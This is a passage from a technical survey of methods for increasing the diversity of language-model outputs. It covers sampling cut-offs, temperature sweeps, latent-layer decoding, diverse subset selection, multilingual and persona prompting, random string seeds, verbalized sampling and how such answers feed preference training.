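The theorem also applies only to cut-offs based on rank. A decoder that could check validity independently of rank could keep the valid token at rank 507 and drop the invalid one at rank 208, so no step would be hard for it. Programs can do this for some tasks, such as checking the syntax of code. For stories, the only check in the study was to finish the answer and grade it, which takes one completion and one grading per candidate token.

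### Uneven probabilities among valid tokens

A model can rank tokens perfectly and still keep repeating a few answers. Banayeeanzade and colleagues call a model shape-calibrated if each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid answers that continue from it. They define diversity as the effective number of valid answers divided by the total number, so it equals 1 when all valid answers are equally likely.

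Their second theorem assumes that the model's ranking is perfect and that the sampler can change only the temperature. It also assumes that all valid answers have the same length, that the number of valid tokens at a position is the same for every valid beginning, and that probability falls by a constant factor from each rank to the next. If at least a share 1 − ε of the answers are valid, diversity is at most e^(−mc), where m is the number of positions with more than one valid token and c is a positive number that depends on ε.

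If a position has v valid tokens, the chance of drawing an invalid one equals the factor by which probability falls over v ranks. If ε is 0.05, that chance can be at most 5%, so with ten valid tokens, probability must fall at least twentyfold over ten ranks. The top token is then about 15 times as likely as the tenth, and the effective number of valid tokens is at most 7.4. Over ten such positions, diversity is at most 0.74^10, or about 5%. As ε approaches zero, c approaches log 2, so each position with more than one valid token at least halves the bound.

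The bound doesn't apply once a cut-off removes the tail. If the ranking is perfect, cutting off the tail at the right place and then sampling at a high temperature reaches full diversity. The two theorems therefore cover different failures, and a real decoder may have both.

Treating all valid answers as equally desirable makes more sense for random numbers than for stories or advice. With stories or advice, some answers may deserve higher probability than others, but the problem for preference learning is that nobody knows in advance which ones.

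### Tests with a known set of valid answers

Two tasks, listing random digits and naming a random US state, need no grader. Banayeeanzade and colleagues calculated the probability of every valid answer directly from the models' scores. For Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, the trade-off between validity and diversity became steeper as the list grew from two digits to four, which is what the second theorem predicts.

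They also tested a cut-off that is given the number of valid tokens at each step, but not which tokens are valid. With this cut-off, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached full validity and full diversity on US states. The model had therefore ranked the valid tokens first, and the ordinary cut-offs had failed only because they kept the wrong number of tokens.

On plain lists of digits, the same cut-off often came close to a perfect score across four model families. It did worse when the digits also had to meet a condition on their sum. That condition is an exact sum in the main text but "at most" the target in the printed prompt. If only exact sums counted as valid, some answers marked wrong did follow the prompt.

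### What a validity filter gained

Banayeeanzade and colleagues built an oracle filter to estimate how much variety rank-based cut-offs lose on open-ended prompts. The filter restricts the first two tokens to ones the grader had marked valid, and normal sampling completes the answer. For the other rules, they tried many combinations of temperature and cut-off and reported the one that gave the most varied answers with at least 80% of them valid.

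| Rule | Embedding diversity | Self-BLEU (lower means more varied wording) |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle filter | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Top-k | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Min-p | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Top-p | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| No cut-off | 0.25 | 0.86 |

Choosing only two tokens differently raised the average cosine distance between answers from 0.33 to 0.40. The opening words of an answer can therefore influence much of what follows, and some training methods use this by varying the first token. However, the standard deviations of the diversity scores are between 0.11 and 0.15, larger than the gap between the oracle and top-k.

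These figures bear on a dispute about min-p. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2025) presented the rule as a way to get creative and coherent text, and *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) replied with a critical analysis. Comparisons at one fixed temperature can mislead, because each rule does best at a different temperature. In Banayeeanzade and colleagues' comparison, which avoided this problem, min-p did better than top-p but worse than top-k. But they tried only four settings of min-p, with none between 0.1 and 0.5, so a better setting may exist.

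### Temperature sweeps that measure meaning

The clearest evidence that temperature can add new meanings comes from database queries. Ambrosia is a collection of ambiguous requests, each with two or three correct readings. For example, "employees with managers in the NYC office" could mean that the employees work there or that their managers do. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* reports how many of these readings appear in pools of queries from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. A reading counts only if a query in the pool returns exactly the right result from the database, so rewording a query doesn't raise the count.

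| Local temperature | Readings found in 25 draws | In 200 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 27.7% | 31.9% |
| 1.0 | 31.1% | 38.4% |
| 1.3 | 32.6% | 41.8% |
| 1.5 | 30.0% | 39.1% |

Coverage rises with temperature up to 1.3 and then falls, as malformed queries become common. Below the peak, temperature matters more than the number of draws. For example, 25 draws at 1.3 yield slightly more readings than 200 draws at 0.6. Even at the best temperature, 23% of the pools of 200 draws contain no correct reading.

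Much higher temperatures can make text meaningless. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let three copies of a model talk to each other for 200 rounds without a topic. They used cosine distance to measure how far each conversation moved from its starting point and how much separate conversations differed.

| Model | Temperature | Distance from the start | Distance between conversations |
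|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4-mini | 0 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4-mini | 2 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Meanwhile, the number of different words rose about 36-fold for Phi-4 and 21-fold for GPT-4-mini. A likely explanation is that the models wrote mostly nonsense at temperature 2, and an embedding model places strings of random words close together. The low distances would then reflect a loss of meaning more than repetition of one idea.

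Kong and colleagues also tested temperatures of 0.5, 0.9 and 1.2 and describe the overall effect as non-monotonic, so the results at the two extremes are a poor guide to moderate settings. No temperature raised either distance significantly after a correction for multiple tests, but with three conversations per setting, the study could easily have missed a modest gain. Each model also read the earlier conversation before writing, unlike a model that answers the same prompt afresh each time.

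Recent reasoning models may respond less to temperature than Gemma 2 did. In *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training*, Tan, Parascandolo and colleagues (2026) measured pass@n at temperatures of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Higher temperatures raised the scores of QwQ-32B, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The scores of MiMo-7B-RL and the "Thinking" versions of Qwen3 changed little or fell.

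Tan and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning, which they say leaves almost all the probability on one token. In Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the top token typically has more than 90% and the top two together more than 99%. But QwQ-32B also went through reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning alone can't explain the difference. The sweep stops at a temperature of 0.6 because higher temperatures could cause endless loops, so it leaves out the range where Gemma 2 gained most on Ambrosia. Pass@n counts correct answers, so the models may have used new approaches even where the line is flat.

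### Drawing on earlier layers

Tan and colleagues propose Latent Exploration Decoding, which uses uncertainty from inside the model. A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, and only the last one normally feeds the output step that scores the next token. Applying that step to an earlier layer gives a provisional set of probabilities, which is usually less certain. For each token, the method works like this:

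1. It takes the tokens that the final layer ranks highest, 20 in the main experiments.
2. It reads off the probabilities that each of the last several layers gives to those tokens.
3. It adds these up from the final layer backwards, one layer at a time, and rescales each running total so that it sums to 1.
4. It samples from the running total with the highest entropy, which is the most even one.

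The decoder tends to sample normally when the final layer assigns a high probability to its top token. It also samples normally once the model has finished reasoning and begins its final answer. Removing the normal sampling branch lowered pass@1 for Qwen3-4B-Thinking from 79.3% to 64.6%, and removing the restriction to top tokens made most answers run to the length limit.

The table compares ordinary sampling with Latent Exploration Decoding, averaged over six benchmarks in mathematics, science and code.

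| Model | Pass@1, ordinary | Pass@1, latent | Pass@16, ordinary | Pass@16, latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78.2% | 79.3% | 89.2% | 89.9% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 70.2% | 70.8% | 86.2% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 83.7% | 83.9% | 90.9% | 92.5% |

The average gains are 0.67 points in pass@1 and 0.92 in pass@16 (the abstract gives 0.61 and 1.03). More than half of the largest model's gain in pass@16 comes from GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Pass@16 is a poor measure of exploration for these questions, since sixteen random guesses among four options include the right one 99% of the time. On the AIME mathematics contests, a gain of 3.3 points means one more problem solved.

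One example suggests that a single token can sometimes redirect a solution. Ordinary decoding chose "actually" at one point, and the model went on listing cases until it ran out of space. The latent method chose "wait" there, and the model re-examined the problem and found a shortcut. A model trained on the latent method's samples also scored slightly higher under ordinary decoding (43.1%) than one trained on ordinary samples (42.0%).

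It is less clear that the earlier layers hold variety left over from before post-training. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that models trained by reinforcement learning stay uncertain through more of their layers than their base versions do. In the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy drops below 2.5 nats by layer 10, while in the trained version it stays above 5 nats until layer 15 to 20. Training may have added some of the uncertainty that the method uses. The method also picks only among the final layer's top tokens, so it can make the probabilities more even but can't reach a valid token at rank 507.

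### From diverse beam search to varied subsets

All these methods draw each answer independently. Diverse beam search, which Vijayakumar and colleagues published in 2018, was an early attempt to make answers differ. Ordinary beam search extends several partial answers at once and keeps the most likely ones, which often end up nearly identical. Diverse beam search divides the partial answers into groups and penalises a group for choosing tokens similar to those in other groups.

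The penalty acts on tokens, so it has the same weakness as temperature. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* tested it with ten groups on open-ended prompts, using a single penalty strength. Only 58% of the two-word sequences in the answers were distinct, compared with 83% for ordinary sampling at temperature 0.6, and the answers were also closer in meaning to one another.

The paper's own method, PoolDPP, samples a large pool of answers in the ordinary way and then picks a subset whose members differ. It represents each answer as an arrow that points in the direction of the answer's embedding and is longer if the answer is more probable. It picks the subset with a determinantal point process, which gives each possible subset a probability proportional to the squared volume that its arrows span. Similar answers have nearly parallel arrows, which span almost no volume, so they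 are unlikely to be picked together.

For two arrows of length 1, the squared volume is 1 − c², where c is their cosine similarity. A pair of paraphrases with a similarity of 0.95 scores 0.10, and a pair of different ideas with a similarity of 0.7 scores 0.51. Probability can reverse this order. If the second pair includes an answer 100 times less likely than the others, that pair's score falls to 0.005. PoolDPP therefore raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is now the global temperature. At T = 10, a factor of 100 shrinks to 1.6, and the pair of different ideas again scores higher, at 0.32.

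PoolDPP has two versions. One draws a subset at random according to these scores. Its results provably approach those of an ideal sampler over all possible answers as the pool grows. The other builds a subset greedily, adding at each step the answer that increases the volume most. That proof doesn't cover the greedy version, which did better in the mathematics test below.

### When selection helps

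The test used 100 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. For each problem, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct wrote 100 answers at temperature 1.2, and each method chose ten of them.

| Method | Pass@10 |
|---|---|
| Ten ordinary samples | 73.5% |
| K-means (best temperature, 0.8) | 76.3% |
| PoolDPP, greedy | 77.7% |
| Share of pools with a correct answer | 88.9% |

PoolDPP closed about a quarter of the gap between ordinary samples and the ceiling. Almost all of the gain came from the three hardest of the five difficulty levels. K-means, a standard clustering method, did nearly as well when used to sort the embeddings into ten clusters and take the most probable answer from each. The difference of 1.4 points was not statistically significant. The benefit therefore seems to come from spreading out the selection, and may not require determinants.

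The pools contained 21.5 different final answers on average. Each problem has only one correct answer, so at least 20 of those were wrong, whereas several different metaphors for time can all be good. The answers varied this much because the problems were hard for the model and the temperature was high.

Selecting for variety helps when the correct answer is rare, which fits the larger gains on hard problems. Suppose a pool of samples contains about 21.5 different answers, and a selector keeps one copy of each and picks ten at random. Its picks include the correct answer 47% of the time, however common that answer is in the pool. Ten random draws from the full pool do better only if the correct answer makes up at least 6% of the samples.

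The result was reversed on the easier problems in GSM8K, where ordinary sampling reached a pass@10 of 92.5% and neither version of PoolDPP exceeded 91.5%. The greedy version also reduced the share of individual solutions that were correct from 68% to 50%. Stochastic beam search, which draws ten answers without replacement, reached a pass@10 of 93.8%.

Gemini 3.6 Flash also judged whether pairs of GSM8K solutions with the same final answer used different reasoning. The table shows the shares for all pairs in which both solutions gave a final answer in the required format.

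| | Ordinary samples | PoolDPP, greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Different final answers | 12% | 31% |
| Same answer, different derivation | 9% | 11% |
| Only the wording differs | 79% | 58% |

Selection mostly added different final answers and hardly any new ways of reaching the same one. It also favoured broken solutions. Of 2,250 possible pairs, 1,475 had two properly formatted answers under ordinary sampling, but only 466 did under PoolDPP. Part of that drop may come from PoolDPP's higher temperature, which was 1.2 rather than the 1 used for ordinary sampling.

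How well selection works depends heavily on what the embedding measures. In a separate test on GSM8K, the researchers made two edits to each solution, one that changed the final answer and one that changed only the wording. The wording edit moved the embedding further about 95% of the time. Instructing the embedding model to focus on the answer and the arithmetic reduced this to 85%. When the researchers added each solution's final answer directly to its embedding, pass@10 rose to 97.5%, close to the ceiling of 98.7%. Selection can therefore work very well when it compares answers on the feature that matters, but that feature is harder to extract from stories or advice.

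As with best-of-n, selection can only return answers that are already in the pool. On Ambrosia, pools of 200 contained 38% to 39% of the correct readings at the temperatures used, and the best choice of three queries found 25%. A larger pool raises this limit, but generating answers takes much longer than selecting them. In the open-ended test, drawing 400 answers took about 20 seconds and the greedy selection took 13 milliseconds.

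In an online loop, choosing a spread-out subset would give raters two answers that differ in substance whenever the pool contains two such answers. It could also pair a sound answer with a broken one, which would teach the reward model little about which ideas people prefer. A metaphor as rare as the rarest that Schaeffer and colleagues labelled, at about 0.3%, would appear in only 26% of pools of 100 answers. Selection could make sure that a rater saw it in those pools, but couldn't add it to the others.

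## Experiments that vary the prompt

Adding text to the prompt changes the distribution that the answers come from, so it can add ideas that the pool lacks. Selection can't do this, and a higher temperature mostly changes the wording. For example, a metaphor that the model almost never writes for "Write a metaphor about time" may be common for "Write a metaphor about time, taken from cooking". Schaeffer and colleagues tested one new prompt wording at a time, whereas most of the experiments below fill one pool with answers to many prompts.

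### What a mixture of prompts adds

Let x be the original prompt, let c₁ to c_k be k pieces of added text, and let w_i be the share of answers written with c_i. The pool then comes from the mixture

q(y | x) = Σ w_i π(y | x, c_i).

A mode's probability in the mixture is the weighted average of its probabilities under the separate prompts. A mode that every prompt misses is still missing, but the mixture can contain more modes than any one prompt gives. In this invented example, half the answers come from each prompt:

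| | River | Thief | Soup | Effective number of modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 90% | 10% | 0% | 1.38 |
| Cooking prompt | 10% | 0% | 90% | 1.38 |
| Mixture | 50% | 5% | 45% | 2.35 |

Suppose the second prompt is a request for rhyme instead of cooking, and the policy still writes about a river 90% of the time and a thief 10% of the time. The mixture may contain twice as many different texts, but the effective number of modes stays at 1.38.

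The logarithm of the mixture's effective number equals the average of the separate prompts' log effective numbers plus the mutual information between prompt and mode. Mutual information measures how much knowing the mode helps identify the prompt that produced it. It is zero if all prompts give the same mode probabilities and at most log k for k prompts, so mixing two prompts can at most double the typical effective number of a single prompt.

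Mixing prompts also dilutes the benefit of any one prompt that makes a mode more likely. Suppose a mode has probability 30% under one of twenty prompts and 1% under the other nineteen. One draw from each prompt finds it 42% of the time, compared with 18% for twenty draws from a plain prompt that gives it 1%. But if the plain prompt gives it 5%, twenty plain draws find it 64% of the time, more often than the mixture does.

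### Thinking in other languages

Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, changed the language of a model's written reasoning while keeping the question and answer in English. They started the reasoning with a translation of "Okay, the user is asking" into the chosen language, and the model continued in that language. After the reasoning, they inserted an English sentence to introduce an English-only answer.

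They drew 15 answers per question at temperature 0.6, either all with the same thinking language or one with each of 15 thinking languages. The table gives the number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench as a percentage of the 15.

| Model | English | Average of 14 other languages | Best single language | 15 languages mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.6% | 36.0% | 41.3% | 43.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 26.2% | 31.5% | 36.9% | 38.0% |
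| Qwen3-32B | 35.0% | 40.3% | 43.4% | 46.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 38.3% | 46.0% | 52.4% | 52.1% |

For Qwen3-8B, the number of distinct answers rose from 4.3 to 6.6. About half of that gain came from having the model think in a single language other than English, and the rest came from mixing languages.

The effects of temperature and language also combined. With Qwen3-8B, mixed languages at temperature 1.0 gave about as many distinct answers as English at 2.0. Xu and Zhang measured quality only for single languages at the default temperature, not for these mixed-language samples. In the single-language tests, GPT-4o mini's average score out of 100 was 1.0 to 2.2 points lower for the other languages than for English.

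They see no clear pattern of lower quality in languages with more varied answers, but the DeepSeek model's results show one. Its four lowest-scoring languages (Hebrew, Tagalog, Norwegian and Danish) are among the five with the most varied answers. Hebrew scored 89.2, compared with 95.8 for English, so some of the extra variety there may come from worse answers.

### Asking in other languages

Multilingual prompting translates the question into several languages. In *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025) asked each question once each in English, Chinese and Japanese, and told the model each time that it was an assistant who speaks that language. An enhanced version added a name, a birthplace and a favourite food. They also tested "multicultural" prompts, which assign the same cultural viewpoints but stay in English.

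One test used statements about social norms on which people disagree, with two options for agreeing and two for disagreeing. Every method gave three answers per statement, so the answers could only be unanimous or split two to one on whether to agree. GPT-4o's normalised entropy of agreement was 0.076 with three English paraphrases, 0.128 at temperature 1.3, 0.150 with random personas and 0.247 with enhanced multilingual prompts. This means its answers split on roughly 8% of statements with paraphrases and about a quarter with multilingual prompts. The enhanced prompts scored 0.245 when used only in English, so their cultural cues can account for nearly all of GPT-4o's gain in this test.

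Xu and Zhang compared the two language methods on questions from the World Values Survey, with 15 answers per method. The scores are entropies on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | English | Temperature 1.0 | Request for novel answers | Multilingual prompting | Mixed thinking languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40.0 | 39.0 | 52.7 | 52.0 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.6 | 32.7 | 38.0 | 45.1 | 48.4 |
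| Qwen3-32B | 40.1 | 43.6 | 53.4 | 46.1 | 50.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 52.3 | 60.1 | 54.7 | 67.2 | 73.3 |

Mixed thinking languages came first for three of the four models. For Qwen3-32B, simply requesting novel answers worked better.

Entropy on multiple-choice questions is a flawed measure of viewpoints, because a model that picks options at random gets the highest score. If a model understands some languages poorly, its confused answers count as variety. Wang, Pan and colleagues checked for this with school mathematics problems in several languages. Accuracy fell by around 5% for GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llama, and by almost nothing for GPT-4o mini.

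The language of the prompt mattered more for facts. For prompts for the names of people in various professions, annotators searched for 105 of the Chinese names from each method. They confirmed 88% of the names from Chinese prompts, but only 73% of those from English prompts with a Chinese cue. With the enhanced cues, the figures were 92% and 81%.

### Random strings as seeds

Varying a prompt's language or viewpoint steers answers in directions that someone has chosen. A random string has no meaning, so it can vary the answer only if the model uses it to make a choice. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) instruct the model to write a random string and then use it to decide what to answer.

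In tasks with known options, the models mostly used one of two procedures. The simpler one adds the characters' numerical codes, divides the sum by a fixed number and keeps the remainder. For example, the characters k, 7 and Q have codes 107, 55 and 81, which total 243. To choose heads 30% of the time and tails 70%, the model could divide by 10 and let remainders 0 to 2 mean heads. Dividing 243 by 10 leaves 3, so the answer is tails. The other procedure, a rolling hash, first multiplies each code by a power that depends on the character's position, so the order of the characters affects the result.

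The string doesn't have to be perfectly random. Suppose the characters are independent and the remainders have M possible values, where M is prime. Misaki and Akiba prove that the total variation distance between the distribution of the final remainder and a uniform one is at most

(√(M − 1)/2) × (2d)^n,

where n is the number of characters and d is the same distance for a single character's remainder. (Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.) With M = 3, d = 0.3 and 20 characters, the limit is about 0.00003. If d is above 0.5, the formula gives no useful limit. A second theorem allows characters to depend on earlier ones, but it requires a randomly chosen hash function.

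The experiments used 100 answers per task and repeated each task ten times. The table gives 1,000 times the Jensen-Shannon divergence between DeepSeek-R1's answers and the requested probabilities. A value of zero means a perfect match.

| Task | Plain request | String seed | Random number generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads or tails, 50% each | 36.1 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Heads 30%, tails 70% | 69.6 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
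| Rock, paper or scissors, equal | 106.3 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Nine options, one with 36% | 138.2 | 18.1 | 13.7 |

On the 30–70 task without the string, GPT-4o scored 117.3 in every repetition, which is exactly the score for always answering "tails". With the string, its score fell to 9.6.

Open-ended prompts come without a list of options, so the model has to create them. DeepSeek-R1 usually listed some candidates and used the string to pick one. For creative prompts, it more often wrote a template and used the string several times to fill in different parts. On the curated NoveltyBench prompts, each method gave eight answers:

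| Method | Distinct answers out of 8 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a diverse answer, temperature 0.6 | 4.70 | 5.17 |
| Temperature 1.0 | 5.57 | 6.03 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 5.63 | 5.57 |
| String seed | 6.19 | 5.92 |

The string gave the most distinct answers, but utility was slightly higher at temperature 1.0. Repeats earn no utility, so more distinct answers of the same quality should score higher. The additional answers were therefore probably somewhat worse on average. This was clearest for opinions, where the string gave 5.87 distinct answers with a utility of 4.35, compared with 5.04 and 4.92 at temperature 1.0. All methods wrote the same number of answers, but generating and processing a string takes extra tokens.

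The method depends on the model's ability to do the arithmetic, and models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters may fail at it. A model may also use only the first character, which is often far from random.

Models are much worse at choosing randomly without such a procedure. In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 list options for one decision at a time, such as a story's setting, and used an outside random number generator to pick among them. When they told the model to make the random choice itself, its picks clustered around the middle of the list, and the Vendi score, which measures diversity, fell from 10.6 to 5.3 on chat prompts.

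In *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025), small models given random prefixes produced varied solutions even under greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. One suggested reason is that a prefix fixed in advance helps the model coordinate several linked choices, which it would otherwise make one token at a time. The experiments used minimal artificial tasks, and the paper leaves open whether the technique works on other tasks.

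### Personas, strategies and irrelevant text

A persona is a short description of the person the model should answer as. *Breaking Homogeneity* (Moon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared random personas with personas chosen to differ from one another. The most elaborate method had a language model rewrite personas repeatedly, kept those whose embeddings were far from the rest, and then picked a widely separated set. Gemma-4-31B then answered as the personas in each set.

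In a test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, every condition produced 25 uses per object. These fell into about 7 categories without personas, 8 with random personas and 11 with the evolved ones. Because the categories are kinds of use, the evolved personas changed more than the tone of the answers. The average usefulness rating was 4.30 without personas, 4.28 with random personas and about 4.1 with the evolved ones.

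A prompt written to elicit creativity produced roughly 12 to 13 categories, more than any persona set alone, but it lowered usefulness to about 3.4. Adding the evolved personas to that prompt raised the number of categories to more than 14 without lowering usefulness further.

On Infinity-Chat questions, with 50 answers each, the average cosine similarity between answers fell from 0.946 without personas to 0.864 with random personas and 0.798 with evolved ones. Some of this drop could come from differences in style.

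For programming problems, suggesting different problem-solving strategies in the prompt helped much more than assigning the model a role, and adding irrelevant text didn't help. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, drew 100 solutions per problem from GPT-4o mini on the MBPP set of Python problems. The share of problems with at least one correct solution (pass@100) was 82.1% with the plain prompt, 82.6% with roles such as "mentor" or "innovator", and 89.9% with suggested strategies. It was 81.6% when they inserted "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem.

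A second test varied the relevance of the text added to the prompt in five steps, from baking ideas to a word-for-word repetition of the question. Ideas about the problem itself gave the best results. Rephrasing the question helped less, and neither the baking ideas nor the repetition improved on the plain prompt.

Wang, Chen and colleagues explain the pattern with a theorem that requires the added texts to differ in how likely they are to lead to a correct answer, and each to work nearly as well overall as the plain prompt. Suppose a model solves one problem half the time with prompt A and never solves another, while prompt B reverses those rates. Ten samples with prompt A would never solve the second problem, but five with each prompt would include a correct answer to either problem 97% of the time. Mixing prompts helps only if something can recognise the correct answer, since a majority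 vote among the ten samples would often discard it.

These comparisons hold the number of answers constant, but not always the number of calls to a model. Producing the injected ideas takes extra calls, and Geng and colleagues' algorithm makes one request per decision and three more per answer. Counting answers rather than calls, Geng and colleagues found that about 23 answers from their method covered as many effective modes as 256 persona answers from Claude Opus 4.8, and about 7 covered as many as 256 answers to prompts with a random string supplied from outside. Personas thus gave more variety than strings in this test, though in String Seed of Thought the model writes the string itself and works out a choice from it. Geng and colleagues counted only answers whose quality exceeded 95% of the plain prompt's average, so poor answers could not inflate the result.

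### Training under the original prompt

Adding text c to a prompt x creates a problem in preference learning that doesn't arise in inference experiments. The policy writes an answer y with probability π(y | x, c), but users will send x alone. Training should therefore improve π(y | x), which means removing c from the record of the comparison.

Removing the text added to the prompt x doesn't harm the reward model if the rater sees only x and both answers make sense as replies to x. The Bradley-Terry formula applies to any two answers, whatever produced them. For example, a cooking metaphor for time is a valid reply to a request for a metaphor about time, even though a different prompt produced it.

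The label becomes misleading when the judgement or the answer depends on c. Suppose a user asks which car to buy, and the added text describes someone who loves vintage cars. A rater who sees that description may prefer an answer that recommends a 1965 Mustang. When c is then removed from the prompt, the reward model learns to score that recommendation highly for anyone. Hiding c from the rater fixes this problem, but it doesn't help when the persona appears in the answer itself, as in "As a nurse with thirty years of experience". If that answer wins because it sounds authoritative, training teaches the policy to claim experience it doesn't have.

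Text added to a prompt can also make the model carry out a good idea badly. English prompts with a Chinese cue produced more names that annotators could not confirm than prompts written in Chinese did. A rater who checks the names will reject such answers, and the reward model may learn to give lower scores to answers that name Chinese singers, even though the problem was the invented names.

The policy update must also use the original prompt, without the persona, to compute both probabilities in DPO's reward: the answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference policy. Suppose an answer has probability e^(−40) with the persona and e^(−60) without it. If a program leaves the persona in the reference calculation only, then at β = 0.1 the answer has a reward of −2 instead of 0 before training has changed the policy.

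Methods that estimate the policy's average reward from its own samples need a further correction. If a mode has probability 1% under x and 30% under the changed prompt, each answer from that mode should be weighted by about 1/30. This makes the estimate correct on average but removes the extra influence the rare mode gained from the changed prompt. DPO can fit comparisons from any source without this correction.

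When a model thinks in Hebrew before answering in English, the answer may make sense without the reasoning. But if the training text includes the reasoning, a preference for that answer also trains the policy to think in Hebrew about English questions. A random string and the arithmetic that follows it cause the same problem. Leaving this text out of training avoids this, but then the update no longer trains the reasoning that led to the answer.

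Geng and colleagues suggest training a model on the varied answers from their method but did not test this, so how much of the variety would carry over to the original prompt x is uncertain. Training on x could also narrow the answers to the changed prompts, since the same weights produce the answers to every prompt.

### Who chooses what varies

In most of these experiments, researchers decided what should vary. Wang, Pan and colleagues used English, Chinese and Japanese for their main tests because they speak all three, and their software lets users choose others. Eleven of Xu and Zhang's 15 languages are European, and none is native to Africa or South Asia. Their larger test drew on about 100 languages, but varying the language leaves out differences between people who share one, such as age, class or politics.

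Choosing personas for variety can make them unrepresentative. Moon and colleagues also built a set of personas to represent their original pool, and about 90% of the pool lay within a fixed distance of a persona in that set. For the evolved set, which gave the most varied answers, 0.2% of the pool lay within that distance. Raters would see a wider range of ideas from the evolved personas, but few of the viewpoints common in the pool.

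Personas also leave some features of the answer unchanged. When Geng and colleagues asked for a horror story about a Singapore apartment, every method they compared with their own, including personas and random strings, produced only third-person stories. Their method, in which the model identifies the decisions to vary, also produced several in the second person.

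## Experiments in which the model proposes its own alternatives

A model that tells the same joke in five separate conversations can usually tell five different jokes if one prompt asks for five. In separate conversations, each joke comes from the same distribution, so the favourite has the same high probability every time. In a list, each item depends on the ones before it. The probability of a list y₁ to y_k is

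π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × ... × π(y_k | x, y₁, ..., y_{k−1}),

where x is the request for k answers. Lists in ordinary text seldom repeat an item, so a model trained on such text gives the favourite a low probability once it is on the list.

Suppose a policy compares time to a river in 90% of its answers. If it writes five answers separately, there is a 59% chance that all five use the river, whereas a list of five different ideas always includes four others. For exploration, it matters whether those four are ideas that separate answers almost never contain or the same four runners-up every time.

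### Verbalized sampling

*Verbalized Sampling*, the paper that attributes part of diversity collapse to raters' preference for familiar text, proposes changing the list prompt slightly to ask for five responses "with their corresponding probabilities". The user can keep the whole list or draw one answer according to the stated probabilities. One variant has the model think step by step before writing the list, and another asks for five more answers in the same conversation.

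The argument for the method assumes that typicality bias has sharpened the model so much that it always gives the most typical reply to any prompt. Such a model answers a request for a joke with the most typical joke, but it answers a request for a list with the most typical list, which still contains several jokes. A list with probabilities could also reproduce the base model's distribution. The proof of this assumes that the list contains every possible answer with the right probability, but small errors in the stated probabilities cause equally small errors in the result.

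The proof shows that a list can represent the base model's distribution, but it gives no reason to expect the model to write the right probabilities or include the rare answers. If typicality bias also applies to lists, it probably favors lists of well-known jokes. A fully collapsed model would return the same list each time, so six requests for five jokes would still produce only five different jokes.

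The main experiments had ten models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, continue poems and write stories and jokes. Each method produced 30 answers per prompt, and the list methods generated five at a time. The table shows the average cosine distance between answers, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate answers | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
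| One answer per turn, earlier ones in view | 14.9 | 26.0 | 57.6 |
| Plain list | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| List with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
| Reasoning, then list with probabilities | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |

The plain list accounts for most of the improvement over separate answers. For stories, poems and jokes, it achieves 59%, 66% and 89% of the gain from the list with probabilities.

Human ratings divide the credit differently. People compared pairs of answers on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

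| Task | Separate answers | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, the plain list again produces nearly all of the gain, but for stories it produces almost none. Each average comes from only 30 pairs from a single model, and one person rated most of the pairs, so differences of around 0.3 could easily be noise.

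Joke quality, as graded by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fell slightly. The average over the ten models was 84.0 out of 100 for separate answers, 83.9 for plain lists and 82.8 for lists with probabilities. Llama 3.1 70B lost the most, falling from 84.3 to 76.4. The paper reports that larger models gain 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones, but its results for jokes don't follow that pattern, since GPT-4.1 gained 33 points and GPT-4.1 mini gained 37.

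One experiment suggests that the extra variety can make training data more useful. GPT-4.1 wrote 1,000 competition mathematics problems with each method, another model solved them, and the researchers fine-tuned small models on the problems and solutions. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 40.7% on three mathematics benchmarks before fine-tuning. Its average fell to 34.5% after training on problems written in separate answers, but rose to 42.1% with problems from plain lists and 45.5% with problems from lists with probabilities. The methods may also have produced problems of different difficulty, so variety may not explain the whole difference.

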